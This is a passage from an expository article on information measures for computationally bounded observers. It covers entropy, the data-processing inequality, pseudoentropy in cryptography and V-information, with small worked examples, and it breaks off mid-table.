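# Information measures for computationally bounded observers, and whether processing can create usable information

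## What do the classical theorems say that processing cannot do?

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how much one thing reveals about another. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948, largely to work out how many bits a message needs. One of its basic results, the data-processing inequality, is that no computation on a set of data can increase what the data reveal about anything else. This result holds for an observer with unlimited computing power, but people, code-breakers and learning programs have much less. Cryptographers and machine-learning researchers have therefore built other measures of information for these limited observers, and some of these measures can rise when a computer only processes data it already has. This is relevant to, among other things, an argument that a self-improving program cannot gain much without outside input.

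Large prime numbers show why anyone would want a different measure. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number, the product of two 135-digit primes. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, so anybody who has the product has, in one sense, the primes too. Yet hardly anybody could have named them. RSA Security published a list of such products in 1991 and offered cash prizes for the factors, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* RSA-896 was not factored until 19 September 2026. Weis (2026), who factored it with the AI model Claude, prints the number and both primes in *RSA-896*. Checking the primes takes one multiplication, but finding them takes far more computation. Factoring a smaller number, RSA-250, reportedly took a team several months and tens of thousands of computers in 2020.

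By the classical measures, people learned nothing between 18 and 20 September, although in the everyday sense they knew something on the 20th that they had not known on the 18th.

### Entropy, log-loss and mutual information

A small version of the puzzle can be worked by hand. Someone picks two different primes from 11, 13, 17 and 19, with every pair equally likely, and announces only their product.

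| Primes | Product | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 13 | 143 | 3 |
| 11 and 17 | 187 | 7 |
| 11 and 19 | 209 | 9 |
| 13 and 17 | 221 | 1 |
| 13 and 19 | 247 | 7 |
| 17 and 19 | 323 | 3 |

Before the announcement, a forecaster has six pairs to choose among. Log-loss scores a forecast that gives a probability to every possible outcome. The loss is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This is 0 bits if q is 1, 1 bit if q is one half, and infinite if q is 0.

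Here the even forecast, one sixth for each pair, costs log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits, every time. A forecaster with a hunch might put one half on 11 and 13 and one tenth on each of the other pairs. That costs 1 bit one time in six and about 3.322 bits otherwise, an average of 2.935. No forecast beats the even one on average. This minimum is the Shannon entropy of the pair, the lowest average log-loss that any forecast can reach. For a random variable X with probabilities P it comes to

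H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E stands for the average over outcomes. The same number is a lower bound on the average length of a code for sending the outcome to someone else, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, recall in their survey of the classical theory.

Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from seeing something first. Write H(Y|X) for the lowest average log-loss in forecasting Y when the forecaster sees X. Then

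I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Let Y be the pair of primes and X their product. All six products differ, so a forecaster who sees the product can name the pair with certainty, H(Y|X) is zero, and the mutual information is the full 2.585 bits. If the forecaster sees only the product's last digit, a 1 or a 9 still identifies the pair, but a 3 or a 7 leaves two equally likely pairs and a loss of 1 bit. Four of the six products end in 3 or 7, so the average loss is 0.667 bits and the last digit carries 1.918 bits about the primes.

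### The data-processing inequality

Taking the last digit of a number is a small piece of processing, and in the example it destroyed 0.667 bits. The data-processing inequality rules out movement in the other direction. For any function t, in the form that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give it,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof needs only the chain rule for mutual information: what two things together reveal about Y equals what one of them reveals, plus whatever the other adds for someone who has already seen the first. Apply the rule to X and t(X) in both orders:

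I(X, t(X); Y) = I(X;Y) + I(t(X);Y | X)

I(X, t(X); Y) = I(t(X);Y) + I(X;Y | t(X))

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides are equal. The last term of the upper line is zero because t(X) adds no information once X is known. The last term of the lower line cannot be negative, because a forecaster can ignore extra information. Hence I(X;Y) is at least I(t(X);Y). The argument also holds if t uses randomness, provided that randomness is independent of X and Y.

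The two sides are equal when t discards no information about Y. Factoring is such a function: it maps 143 to (11, 13), 187 to (11, 17), and so on. The product and its factorization each carry 2.585 bits about the primes. By this measure, factoring adds no information, whether the number has three digits or 270.

Processing also cannot increase the total information in X, measured without reference to Y: H(f(X)) ≤ H(X) for any function f. The proof is similar. The joint entropy of X and f(X) equals H(X), since X determines f(X), and it also equals H(f(X)) plus the uncertainty about X that remains once f(X) is known. The last digit, for example, has an entropy of 1.918 bits, while the product has 2.585. It follows that a program that takes no random input and always prints the same output produces an object of zero entropy, however long the output and however much work went into it.

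### The shortest program

Entropy is defined for random variables, so it is awkward to apply to a single fixed object such as a book or a string of bits. In the 1960s and 1970s, Andrey Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and others developed a measure for that case. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A million binary digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can compute them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Finzi and colleagues reproduce a counting argument showing that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even 10 bits shorter than itself.

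For this measure, too, there is a theorem against gain from processing:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

The inequality holds because the shortest programs for x and f can be joined by a few fixed lines, of total length c, that pass the output of one to the other. The result is a program for f(x), though perhaps not the shortest. This bound is a little looser than its Shannon counterpart, since processing can add as many bits as the program for f contains. Repetition adds very little more. Applying f a million times lengthens the description only by the number one million, which takes about 20 bits plus a small overhead.

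### Where unlimited computation comes in

None of these formulas mentions time. It is easy to miss how much work the omission does.

H(Y|X) is the lowest average log-loss that a forecaster who sees X can achieve. The minimum runs over every function from values of X to forecasts, including those nobody has a practical way to compute. A function here is just a table, such as one that lists products beside their prime factors. Xu and colleagues point out that the standard definition therefore assumes agents who can use arbitrarily complex prediction schemes, which they call unrealistic. Their example is a stack of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because an agent with infinite computing power could decrypt them, and the mutual information is the same for a reader who cannot.

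The inequality has a second proof, in terms of forecasters, that makes its assumption about computation explicit. Suppose one person holds X and another holds only t(X). The holder of X can compute t(X) and then copy the other's forecast, so holding X is never a disadvantage. This argument is complete if computation is unlimited. But if X is a 270-digit number and t(X) is its factorization, the holder of X may be unable to compute t(X).

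Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program that produces an output, with no limit on the program's running time. A program that factors a number by trying every possible divisor in turn fits in a few lines, so the complexity of two primes given their product is at most a small constant, whatever their size. For RSA-896, that program would have to try more than 10¹³⁴ candidates before it reached the smaller prime.

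### Easy in one direction and hard in the other

Cryptographers usually define a limited observer as one that can run only polynomial-time algorithms, meaning algorithms whose number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length of the input. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² small steps, or roughly 18,000 for the prime factors of RSA-896. Factoring a number by trial division takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with its number of digits. Here, "efficient" means polynomial time, and the definitions in Finzi and colleagues also let the algorithm make random choices and use a modest amount of advice fixed in advance for each input length.

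Polynomial time is a coarse standard of efficiency, since an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps meets it but is useless in practice. Finzi and colleagues use this standard in their own theorems, but they suspect that finer distinctions, such as that between quadratic time and higher powers, matter as much for machine learning.

Any observer can guess right by luck, so the definitions have to ignore very small chances of success. A quantity that depends on a length k is negligible if, for every fixed c, it is below 1/kᶜ once k is large enough. The chance of guessing k coin tosses, 2⁻ᵏ, is negligible, but 1/k¹⁰ is not. This threshold suits polynomial time because an observer who repeats an attempt polynomially many times still has only a negligible chance of success if each attempt does.

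A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute it but no efficient algorithm can invert it, except with negligible probability. To invert f, an algorithm is given f(x) for a randomly drawn x and must find any input, x itself or another, that f maps to the same value. Because x is drawn at random, a function that is hard to invert on only a few inputs does not qualify. The standard candidate is multiplication of two large random primes of equal length.

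A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program G that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that no efficient test can tell from n truly random bits. Here a test D is any efficient algorithm that reads a string and answers 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap between how often it answers 1 on the two kinds of string,

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|,

where s is a random seed and u a truly random string. For a pseudorandom generator, the advantage of every efficient test is negligible. By a theorem of Andrew Yao from 1982, it comes to the same thing to require that no efficient predictor, reading the string from left to right, can guess the next bit more than negligibly better than a coin toss would. The numerical software library JAX produces random numbers in roughly this way, by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key that serves as the seed.

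For such a program, the results of the classical theorems and the efficient tests differ about as much as they can. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. The output has at most 256 bits of entropy, since H(f(X)) ≤ H(X), but it looks like a million coin tosses to every efficient observer. An unlimited observer could run G on all 2²⁵⁶ seeds to check whether a given string is an output, and would almost never mistake a truly random string for one.

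### What rests on assumption

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and pseudorandom generators depend on the assumption that they do. A generator whose output is much longer than its seed is itself a one-way function, because an efficient algorithm that recovered seeds from outputs could also distinguish those outputs from truly random strings, which almost never have a seed. Cryptographers have also proved the converse, that any one-way function can be used to build a generator, but that proof is much harder.

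A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved at the end of November. Checking that f sends x to a given value is quick, so if every quickly checkable problem were quickly solvable, finding such an x would be quick too, and no function would be one-way. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because it would guarantee only that some instances are hard, and a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical ones.

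Cryptographers rely on a record of failed attacks in place of proof. benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, writes that people suspect some problems are hard, but that basically none has been proven hard in the relevant sense. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, bases confidence in a cryptographic system on its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny. Such scrutiny sometimes finds weaknesses. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics beneath some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the methods. They add that the weaknesses have always existed, so the affected functions were never as hard to attack as their users believed.

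"Hard" also has two meanings here, and a problem can be hard in one sense but not the other. The definitions above concern how the work grows as inputs get longer, whereas a code-breaker cares about one key of one size. RSA-896 was a single number, factored with a lot of computing, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged 2,048-bit numbers still out of reach of non-quantum machines. Nearly the reverse happened in November with certain problems about lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which newer encryption relies. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum attack for which the required computation grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected, but is still vastly greater than for previously known attacks at the sizes actually used.

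Breaking one candidate one-way function does not show that none exist, and theorems that assume one-way functions exist remain valid. But any specific claim that a bounded observer cannot extract something from a string is only as well supported as the hardness assumption it relies on. The data-processing inequality needs no such assumption because it allows the observer unlimited computation.

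## How did cryptographers measure the randomness that a bounded observer sees?

A pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits that have little Shannon entropy but look random to every efficient test. Cryptographers wanted to measure this apparent randomness as well as the entropy, and Andrew Yao proposed a way to do so in 1982. Most later work uses the version in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999), known as HILL after its four authors' initials.

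### Entropy by resemblance

A source X has pseudoentropy at least k if there is a source Y, with entropy H(Y) ≥ k, that no efficient test can tell from X with more than negligible advantage. The original definition also requires that an efficient program can sample from Y, but many later authors drop this condition.

A small example illustrates this without any unproved assumption. Suppose two fair coin tosses give bits a and b, and a third bit is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The possible strings are 000, 011, 101 and 110, all equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits. Suppose also that the observer can read only two of the three positions. Any two positions are equally likely to contain 00, 01, 10 or 11, just as with independent tosses, so the source has a pseudoentropy of 3 bits for this observer. Someone who reads all three positions can check whether the number of ones is even. It always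 is for this source, but only half the time for three independent tosses, so this test has an advantage of one half.

For the stretched seed, Y is a million fair tosses, so the pseudoentropy is a million bits, at least 999,744 more than the Shannon entropy. Vadhan and Zheng (2011), in *Characterizing Pseudoentropy and Simplifying Pseudorandom Generator Constructions*, use the general form of this example to explain why pseudoentropy is interesting. The classical theorem H(f(X)) ≤ H(X) still holds for the generator, because the million bits are the entropy of Y, which a bounded observer cannot tell apart from the generator's output.

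When the seed has one fixed length, words like "efficient" and "negligible" have no exact meaning, so many definitions include two explicit parameters: the size s of the largest test allowed, counted in logic gates, and the largest advantage ε it may have. A test can always try some seeds. One that compares the string with the outputs of 2⁶⁰ seeds recognizes about one generator output in 2¹⁹⁶, so its advantage is about 2⁻¹⁹⁶. If it could try half of all the seeds, its advantage would be about one half, and the claim of a million bits would fail. *A Counterexample to the Chain Rule for Conditional HILL Entropy* (Krenn, Pietrzak and Wadia, 2013) calls k the quantity of the entropy and the pair (ε, s) its quality.

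A gap between apparent and true entropy can exist without one-way functions. For example, a source might draw evenly from only 2ᵏ strings in a pool of 2ᵏ⁺ᶜ. Skórski (2013), in *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy*, proved that some sources with about k bits of entropy appear to have k + C bits to every circuit below a size that grows nearly as fast as 2ᵏ. But there may be no efficient way to sample from such a source. By the results of Håstad and colleagues, an efficient program whose output has noticeably more apparent entropy than true entropy exists if and only if one-way functions do.

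### From a one-way function to a generator

Cryptographers introduced pseudoentropy to prove that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator. The proof is easiest to follow starting from a special case, a one-way permutation f, which maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings and never sends two inputs to the same output.

A generator can take two random n-bit strings x and r as its seed and output f(x), r, and the parity of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, the relevant bits of x are 0 and 1, so the parity bit is 1. The seed has 2n bits and the output has 2n + 1. Since f(x) determines x, the parity bit adds no true entropy, but a 1989 theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin shows that it looks like a fair coin toss to every efficient observer. Their proof turns any algorithm that predicts the parity bit with a noticeable edge δ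 into one that inverts f. Running the predictor on many choices of r produces a list of roughly 1/δ² strings that has a good chance of containing x, and applying f to each string shows which one is x.

A generator that adds just one bit to its seed can produce a long output, because it can be run repeatedly. Each round sets aside the last bit of the output and uses the rest as the next seed. A generator that stretches 256 bits to 257 reaches a million bits after 999,744 rounds, and Håstad and colleagues note that the extended generator is almost as secure as the original.

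This argument can fail for a general one-way function because the values f(x) may be far from uniform and many inputs may share one output. In the second case, the parity bit may be truly random to someone who knows f(x) and r, so its apparent entropy is no greater than its true entropy. Håstad and colleagues therefore first built a "false-entropy generator", whose output has more apparent entropy than true entropy. From that they built a "pseudoentropy generator", whose output has more apparent entropy than its seed has true entropy, and from that a pseudorandom generator.

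A later construction by Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan (2013), in *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*, shows where the gap between apparent and true entropy comes from. If 1,024 inputs to a one-way function share the output y, someone who knows y still has 10 bits of true uncertainty about which input x produced it. Suppose a random hash of x (a scrambled version, computed by a randomly chosen rule) is then revealed one bit at a time. Roughly the first ten bits are truly random, and after them x is practically fixed. But no efficient algorithm can find x, so the next few bits, about log₂ n of them for an n-bit input, still look random although they contain almost no true entropy.

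Shannon entropy is an average, but hashing requires a limit on the probability of the most likely value, so the relevant measure is min-entropy, log₂(1/p), where p is that probability. Rubboli, Regula and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic measures of quantum information*, give the example of a loaded die whose faces have probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Its Shannon entropy is 2.125 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit, because a guesser who always names the likeliest face is right half the time.

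Repetition brings the two measures closer together. Over 1,000 rolls, log₂(1/p) for the whole sequence averages 2,125 bits, with a standard deviation of only about 37, so with rare exceptions each sequence has a probability not far from 2⁻²¹²⁵. Repetition also adds up the gaps, which grow in proportion to the number of copies, while the fluctuations grow only with its square root.

A test given all the copies together must still be unable to tell them from comparison copies. The proof replaces the real copies with comparison copies one at a time. If a test could tell the all-real collection from the all-comparison one, it could also tell apart some two neighbouring collections, which differ in only one copy. It could then be used to tell a single real copy from a single comparison copy. An efficient test for a single copy has to make the other copies itself, so it helps if an efficient program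 can sample from Y.

A random hash function can shorten a string with high min-entropy to one that is almost exactly uniform, provided the result is somewhat shorter than the min-entropy. This theorem applies to the comparison source, which really has the entropy, but not to the actual source, which has only pseudoentropy. No efficient test can tell the two sources apart, so none can tell their hashes apart either, because hashing followed by such a test would be an efficient way to distinguish the sources. The hash of the actual source therefore looks uniform to efficient tests too. This hash can be longer than the seed because the source's apparent entropy is greater than the seed's.

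The original construction was far from practical. It needs a seed of order n⁸ bits for a one-way function on n bits, according to Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*. For n = 100, that is 10¹⁶ bits, or more than a petabyte, ignoring constant factors. Haitner and colleagues reduced the exponent to about 4, and Vadhan and Zheng reduced it to about 3, which lowers the same rough estimate to a million bits.

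Vadhan and Zheng also showed that the first step does not need the hash. It can use the string f(x) followed by x and measure its "next-bit pseudoentropy", the sum of each bit's apparent entropy given only the bits before it. The string has n bits of true entropy and at least n + log₂ n bits of next-bit pseudoentropy.

Next-bit pseudoentropy depends on the order of the bits. If a generator's million-bit output comes before its 256-bit seed, the next-bit pseudoentropy is at least a million, because an efficient observer has to predict the output without having seen the seed. If the seed comes first, the next-bit pseudoentropy is 256, because the observer can compute the output from the seed. Ordinary pseudoentropy is about 256 in either order, because the test is given the whole string and can run the generator on the seed.

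### Guessing, compressing and other definitions

Cryptographers have defined apparent randomness in several other ways. *Computational analogues of entropy* (Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson, 2003) compared three definitions based on min-entropy. These are equivalent for an unlimited observer, but some differ greatly for a bounded one. "HILL entropy" now usually means indistinguishability from a source with high min-entropy rather than high Shannon entropy.

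HILL entropy requires a single comparison source that no test can distinguish from the real one, whereas metric entropy allows a different comparison source for each test. Suppose the possible values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the real source always prints 0, and the observer has three tests. Test 1 accepts 0 and 1, test 2 accepts 0 and 2, and test 3 accepts 0 and 3. Test 1 cannot distinguish the source from an even mixture of 0 and 1, because it always accepts both. That mixture has 1 bit of min-entropy, and similar mixtures exist for the other tests, so the metric entropy is at least 1 bit. The HILL entropy is zero because 0 is the only value that passes all three tests, so any other source would sometimes fail at least one of them.

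The disagreement shrinks if the observer can also combine tests. Suppose it picks one of the three tests at random. The actual source always passes. A source with 1 bit of min-entropy prints 0 at most half the time, and any other value passes only one time in three, so this source passes at most two thirds of the time. The metric entropy is now below 1 bit too. Barak and colleagues used the min-max theorem from game theory to prove more generally that metric entropy against somewhat larger tests implies the same amount of HILL entropy. In Skórski's version, the larger tests are averages of about n/δ² tests for n-bit strings, where δ is the loss in ε.

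A source has k bits of Yao entropy if no efficient compressor and decompressor can compress its strings below k bits and recover them. More exactly, if the compressed strings have ℓ bits, the chance of recovering the original must be at most 2^(ℓ−k) + ε. Yao entropy is never lower than HILL entropy, because if a program could compress X but not its look-alike Y, an efficient test could tell them apart. The test would compress a string, decompress it and check whether the original came back.

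Unpredictability entropy measures how hard a value is to guess. In its simplest form, X has k bits of unpredictability entropy given side information Z if no efficient algorithm can guess X from Z with probability above 2⁻ᵏ. Krenn and colleagues point out that without side information this is the same as min-entropy, because a circuit can have the most likely value built into it.

The table compares the measures in three cases, assuming that the generator gives a different output for each seed and that no efficient algorithm inverts the permutation with probability above 2⁻ᵏ.

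| Case | True min-entropy | HILL | Yao | Plain guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million coin tosses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A million bits from a 256-bit seed | 256 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 256 |
| The input x of a one-way permutation, for someone who sees f(x) | 0 | about 0 | at least about k | k |

HILL entropy is zero in the last row because checking a value of x is easy even when finding it is hard. A test given f(x) and a proposed x can apply f to the proposed value and compare the result with f(x). Only the right value passes, and a source with real entropy would often produce a wrong one. So HILL entropy can be far above or far below the guessing measure.

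Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007), in *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*, introduced the name "unpredictability entropy" for a slightly different quantity. Their definition lets a look-alike replace X, then measures how hard the look-alike is to guess. This raises the 256 in the table to about a million. It also means that unpredictability entropy is never below HILL entropy and never above Yao entropy. Reyzin (2011), in *Some Notions of Entropy for Cryptography*, sets out this ordering and adds that it is unclear which of the many variants is the right one.

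Hsiao and colleagues also showed that HILL entropy can be far lower than Yao entropy. Their source outputs a pseudorandom string together with a proof that a generator produced it. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning it convinces a checker without revealing anything else, including the seed. The proof system needs a long random string, which both the source and the observer see. With an n-bit seed, there are at most 2ⁿ generator outputs and, except in rare cases, at most 2²ⁿ acceptable proofs for each. Checking the proof therefore distinguishes this source from any comparison source with at least 3n + 1 bits of entropy, so its HILL entropy is below 3n + 1 bits. But knowing that a string came from a generator does not help compress it, so the Yao entropy is at least the length of the generator's output. For a 256-bit seed and a million-bit output, the formulas give less than 769 bits of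 HILL entropy and at least a million bits of Yao entropy.

This separation relies on the shared random string and on the assumption that a certain problem about square roots modulo a product of two primes is hard. When Hsiao and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether Yao entropy can exceed HILL entropy without side information. They did find a use for the difference, because suitable hash functions can extract more random-looking bits from such a source than one would expect from its HILL entropy.

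### What one leaked bit can do

If X has 100 bits of Shannon entropy and someone reveals 3 bits of information about it, at least 97 bits remain. This follows from the chain rule, and it holds even if the observer already had other information about X. Min-entropy obeys a similar rule if one averages suitably over the side information. Cryptographers rely on these rules when a device leaks part of a secret key.

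HILL entropy obeys the rule for a first leak, since revealing ℓ bits lowers it by at most ℓ, but the permitted advantage ε grows by a factor of about 2^ℓ and the tests must be smaller. Leaking ten bits multiplies ε by about 1,000, which is tolerable if ε was tiny to begin with, but leaking 200 bits would make most guarantees worthless.

For a second leak, the rule can fail completely. Assuming that one-way permutations exist, Krenn and colleagues constructed a secret X, side information Y and a single bit A such that the HILL entropy of X is about 3n given Y, but more than 1.25n lower given both Y and A. With n = 1,000, the one extra bit reduces the entropy from about 3,000 to below 1,750. The rule still fails if the required quality is lowered, because the drop occurs even when the tests are modest in size and the permitted advantage is close to 1.

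Their idea came from deniable encryption, in which a sender under pressure can produce fake random choices that make an encryption of one bit look like an encryption of the opposite bit. Nobody knew whether such schemes existed, but the counterexample needs only some of their properties. In particular, the fake choices need not be efficient to compute.

The chain rule's failure is specific to the ordinary definition of conditional HILL entropy, and there are several ways around it. Yao entropy and unpredictability entropy obey chain rules, with a similar loss of quality. So does a relaxed form of HILL entropy, in which the comparison may replace the side information as well as the secret. In *Modulus Computational Entropy*, Skórski (2013) proposed a stricter definition that controls each test's advantage separately on particular values of the side information, and showed that it covers several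 earlier repairs. Still, the usual proof of the data-processing inequality applies the chain rule twice, so it does not work for ordinary conditional HILL entropy.

### Apparent randomness as prediction loss

The definitions of pseudoentropy so far rely on telling sources apart. Vadhan and Zheng showed that this task is closely related to forecasting.

The link is the KL divergence. For a true distribution P and a forecast Q it is the average of log₂(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, which is the extra log-loss that a forecaster pays for using Q when the truth is P. Let S be an efficient algorithm that sees X and produces a random guess at B, and treat the probabilities of its guesses as its forecast. Then

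average log-loss of S = H(B|X) + KL divergence of the truth from the forecast.

Vadhan and Zheng's theorem applies when B has at most polynomially many possible values. It states that B has pseudoentropy at least H(B|X) + δ given X if and only if no efficient S achieves a divergence of δ or less. Together with the equation, this means that the pseudoentropy of B given X is, up to small errors, the lowest average log-loss that an efficient forecaster can achieve. Ordinary conditional entropy is the lowest average log-loss that any forecaster can achieve, efficient or not.

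The three-bit example fits this pattern. Let B be the third bit, and let the limited forecaster read only one of the other two. An unlimited forecaster has no loss, since the first two bits determine the third. The limited forecaster can do no better than even odds, so it loses 1 bit, the difference between the pseudoentropy of 3 bits and the entropy of 2 bits.

The harder half of the proof builds a forecaster from tests. If B does not have the extra pseudoentropy, then for every source with enough entropy, some efficient test distinguishes it from B. By the min-max theorem, a single mixture of tests, D, works against all of these sources. The proof uses D to build a forecast that gives each value b a probability proportional to 2^(cD(x,b)), where D(x,b) is the chance that D accepts b as genuine and c sets how strongly the forecast favours the values that D accepts. This has the same exponential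 form as the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics. Vadhan and Zheng found an exact formula that relates the forecast's divergence to D's advantage, and it implies that the forecast is good.

The theorem fails without the limit on the number of values. If f is a one-way permutation, finding x from f(x) is hard, so no efficient algorithm can sample from the right distribution. But the pseudoentropy of x given f(x) is close to zero, because a test can check a candidate x by computing f. For long strings, Vadhan and Zheng apply the theorem one bit at a time, which is how they obtained their result on next-bit pseudoentropy.

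The disagreement between HILL entropy and guessing also disappears when Y has few possible values. Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, restate an earlier theorem for a Y whose length grows no faster than log n: no efficient algorithm guesses Y from X with a probability noticeably above 2⁻ᵏ if and only if Y looks like something with k bits of average min-entropy given X. They also construct, for a given limit on the size of the tests, one efficient randomized function that is both the best efficient predictor and the most random look-alike, up to small errors. The same function works for Shannon entropy, min-entropy and some other measures.

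An earlier proof by Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, used multicalibration, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness. A multicalibrated forecaster's probabilities are right on average within every group of cases that a simple test can pick out. The proof is short, but the computation required grows very steeply with the number of values that Y can take. Hu and Vadhan showed that full multicalibration can't avoid this growth, but that a weaker condition is enough for the main theorems.

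### Quantum observers

Chen, Chung and colleagues (2017) began to extend these measures to quantum systems in *Computational Notions of Quantum Min-Entropy*, and found that the gap between true and apparent entropy can be even larger there. A pure quantum state has zero entropy, yet some pure states look completely random to every efficient quantum test that has only non-quantum advice. A classical source needs somewhat more than log n bits of true entropy to look random.

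Avidan, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies*, based their measure on guessing. When the secret A is classical, its computational min-entropy given B reflects how well a quantum circuit of at most s gates can guess A from B. They proved a data-processing inequality that keeps an account of computation. If someone turns B into B′ with a circuit of t gates, then

H_s(A|B′) ≥ H_(s+t)(A|B),

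where the subscript is the observer's budget. Someone with s gates who receives the processed data can do no better than someone with s + t gates who had the original data, because the latter could have done the processing too. Processing can therefore help a bounded observer, but by no more than the same computation would have helped if the observer had been able to afford it.

The mismatch between HILL entropy and guessing also appears in quantum systems. According to Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2026) in *Computational relative entropy*, Avidan and colleagues found that neither quantum version dominates the other. Avidan and colleagues say this is partly because their measure counts the gates in the guessing circuit but not the work of finding that circuit.

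Meyer and colleagues started instead from the KL divergence, whose quantum form is called relative entropy. It measures how quickly the chance of mistaking one state for another falls as the number of copies grows. In their computational version, both the number of copies and the number of gates must be polynomial. The entropy they derive from it is the best rate at which an efficient procedure can compress a quantum source, so it resembles Yao's definition more than HILL's.

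### Randomness and structure

All of these measures quantify what an observer cannot predict, compress or tell from noise. When a generator expands a 256-bit seed into output with a million bits of pseudoentropy, an efficient observer has more to be uncertain about but nothing more to predict with. This helps someone hide a message, but it is evidence that processing can create uncertainty, not usable information.

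Pseudoentropy also cannot distinguish sources that differ in how much there is to learn. Suppose three sources each print the results of 500 coin tosses. The first then repeats the results, the second prints 500 zeros, and the third repeats the results in a fixed scrambled order that an efficient program can undo. Each has 500 bits of pseudoentropy for an observer who knows the rule. A learner who starts without the rule would have to learn very different amounts, from almost nothing for the zeros to a list of 500 positions for the scrambled copy. Finzi and colleagues later used a similar measure of unpredictability, called time-bounded entropy, and added a separate measure for the rule.

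## How does V-information rise when data are processed?

Pseudoentropy measures what a bounded observer cannot predict. Measuring what the observer can use requires specifying what the data are for. Xu and colleagues introduced V-information, which measures how much seeing X helps a limited forecaster predict another variable, Y. Like mutual information, it is the drop in the lowest achievable log-loss, but the forecaster must choose from a specified set of prediction rules.

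### The definition

A prediction rule f takes a value x and returns a forecast f[x], which gives a probability to every possible value of Y. It also returns a forecast f[∅] when there are no data. A predictive family V is a set of such rules, for example all linear regressions, or every setting of the weights in a particular neural network. The two V-entropies are

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of log₂ 1/f[X](Y) over rules f in V,

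H_V(Y|∅) = the lowest average of log₂ 1/f[∅](Y) over rules f in V,

and the V-information from X to Y is the difference between them:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

"Lowest" here includes a value that rules in V approach as closely as one likes without ever reaching it.

The family V must meet one condition, called optional ignorance. If any rule in V can output a forecast P, V must also contain a rule that always outputs P, with or without data. Many models satisfy this because setting some of their weights to zero makes them ignore the input.

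Without optional ignorance, V-information can be negative, or positive between independent variables. Suppose X and Y are separate fair coin tosses, and the family has only one rule, which gives even odds without data and otherwise puts 90% on Y matching X. The average loss is 1 bit without X and 1.737 bits with it, so X would carry −0.737 bits about Y. If the single rule instead puts 90% on heads without data and gives even odds with data, X would carry 0.737 bits about Y. Optional ignorance requires adding a rule that always gives even odds, which makes the V-information zero in both cases. Xu and colleagues prove that under this condition V-information is never negative, and that it is zero whenever X and Y are independent.

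Enlarging V never raises either V-entropy, but the difference between them, the V-information, can rise or fall. For some unusual families, it can exceed the mutual information. Suppose X is a copy of a fair coin toss Y, and V allows only forecasts of 99% for one side and 1% for the other. The average loss is 3.329 bits without X and 0.014 bits with it, so the V-information is 3.315 bits, although the mutual information is only 1 bit. If V includes the forecast that matches the overall frequencies of Y, as most families in practical use do, then H_V(Y|∅) is the Shannon entropy of Y and the V-information can't exceed the mutual information.

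Several older measures are special cases of V-information. When V contains every possible rule, V-information is mutual information. When each rule forecasts a bell curve with a variance of one half, centred on a linear function of X, V-information in natural-log units is the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains. If Y has a variance of 4 and the regression explains three quarters of it, the V-information is 3.

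### Two bits and their XOR

The three-bit source that illustrated pseudoentropy also gives a simple example of a rise in V-information. Its first two bits, a and b, are fair coin tosses, and the third, y, is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose V is logistic regression on a and b. Each rule computes a score s = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b and gives y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Without seeing a and b, a rule can give y = 1 any fixed probability, and the best choice is 1/2, so H_V(Y|∅) is 1 bit.

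To find H_V(Y|X), we define the margin m of a forecast as s when y is 1 and −s when y is 0, so the forecast favours the right answer when m is positive.

| a, b | y | Margin |
|---|---|---|
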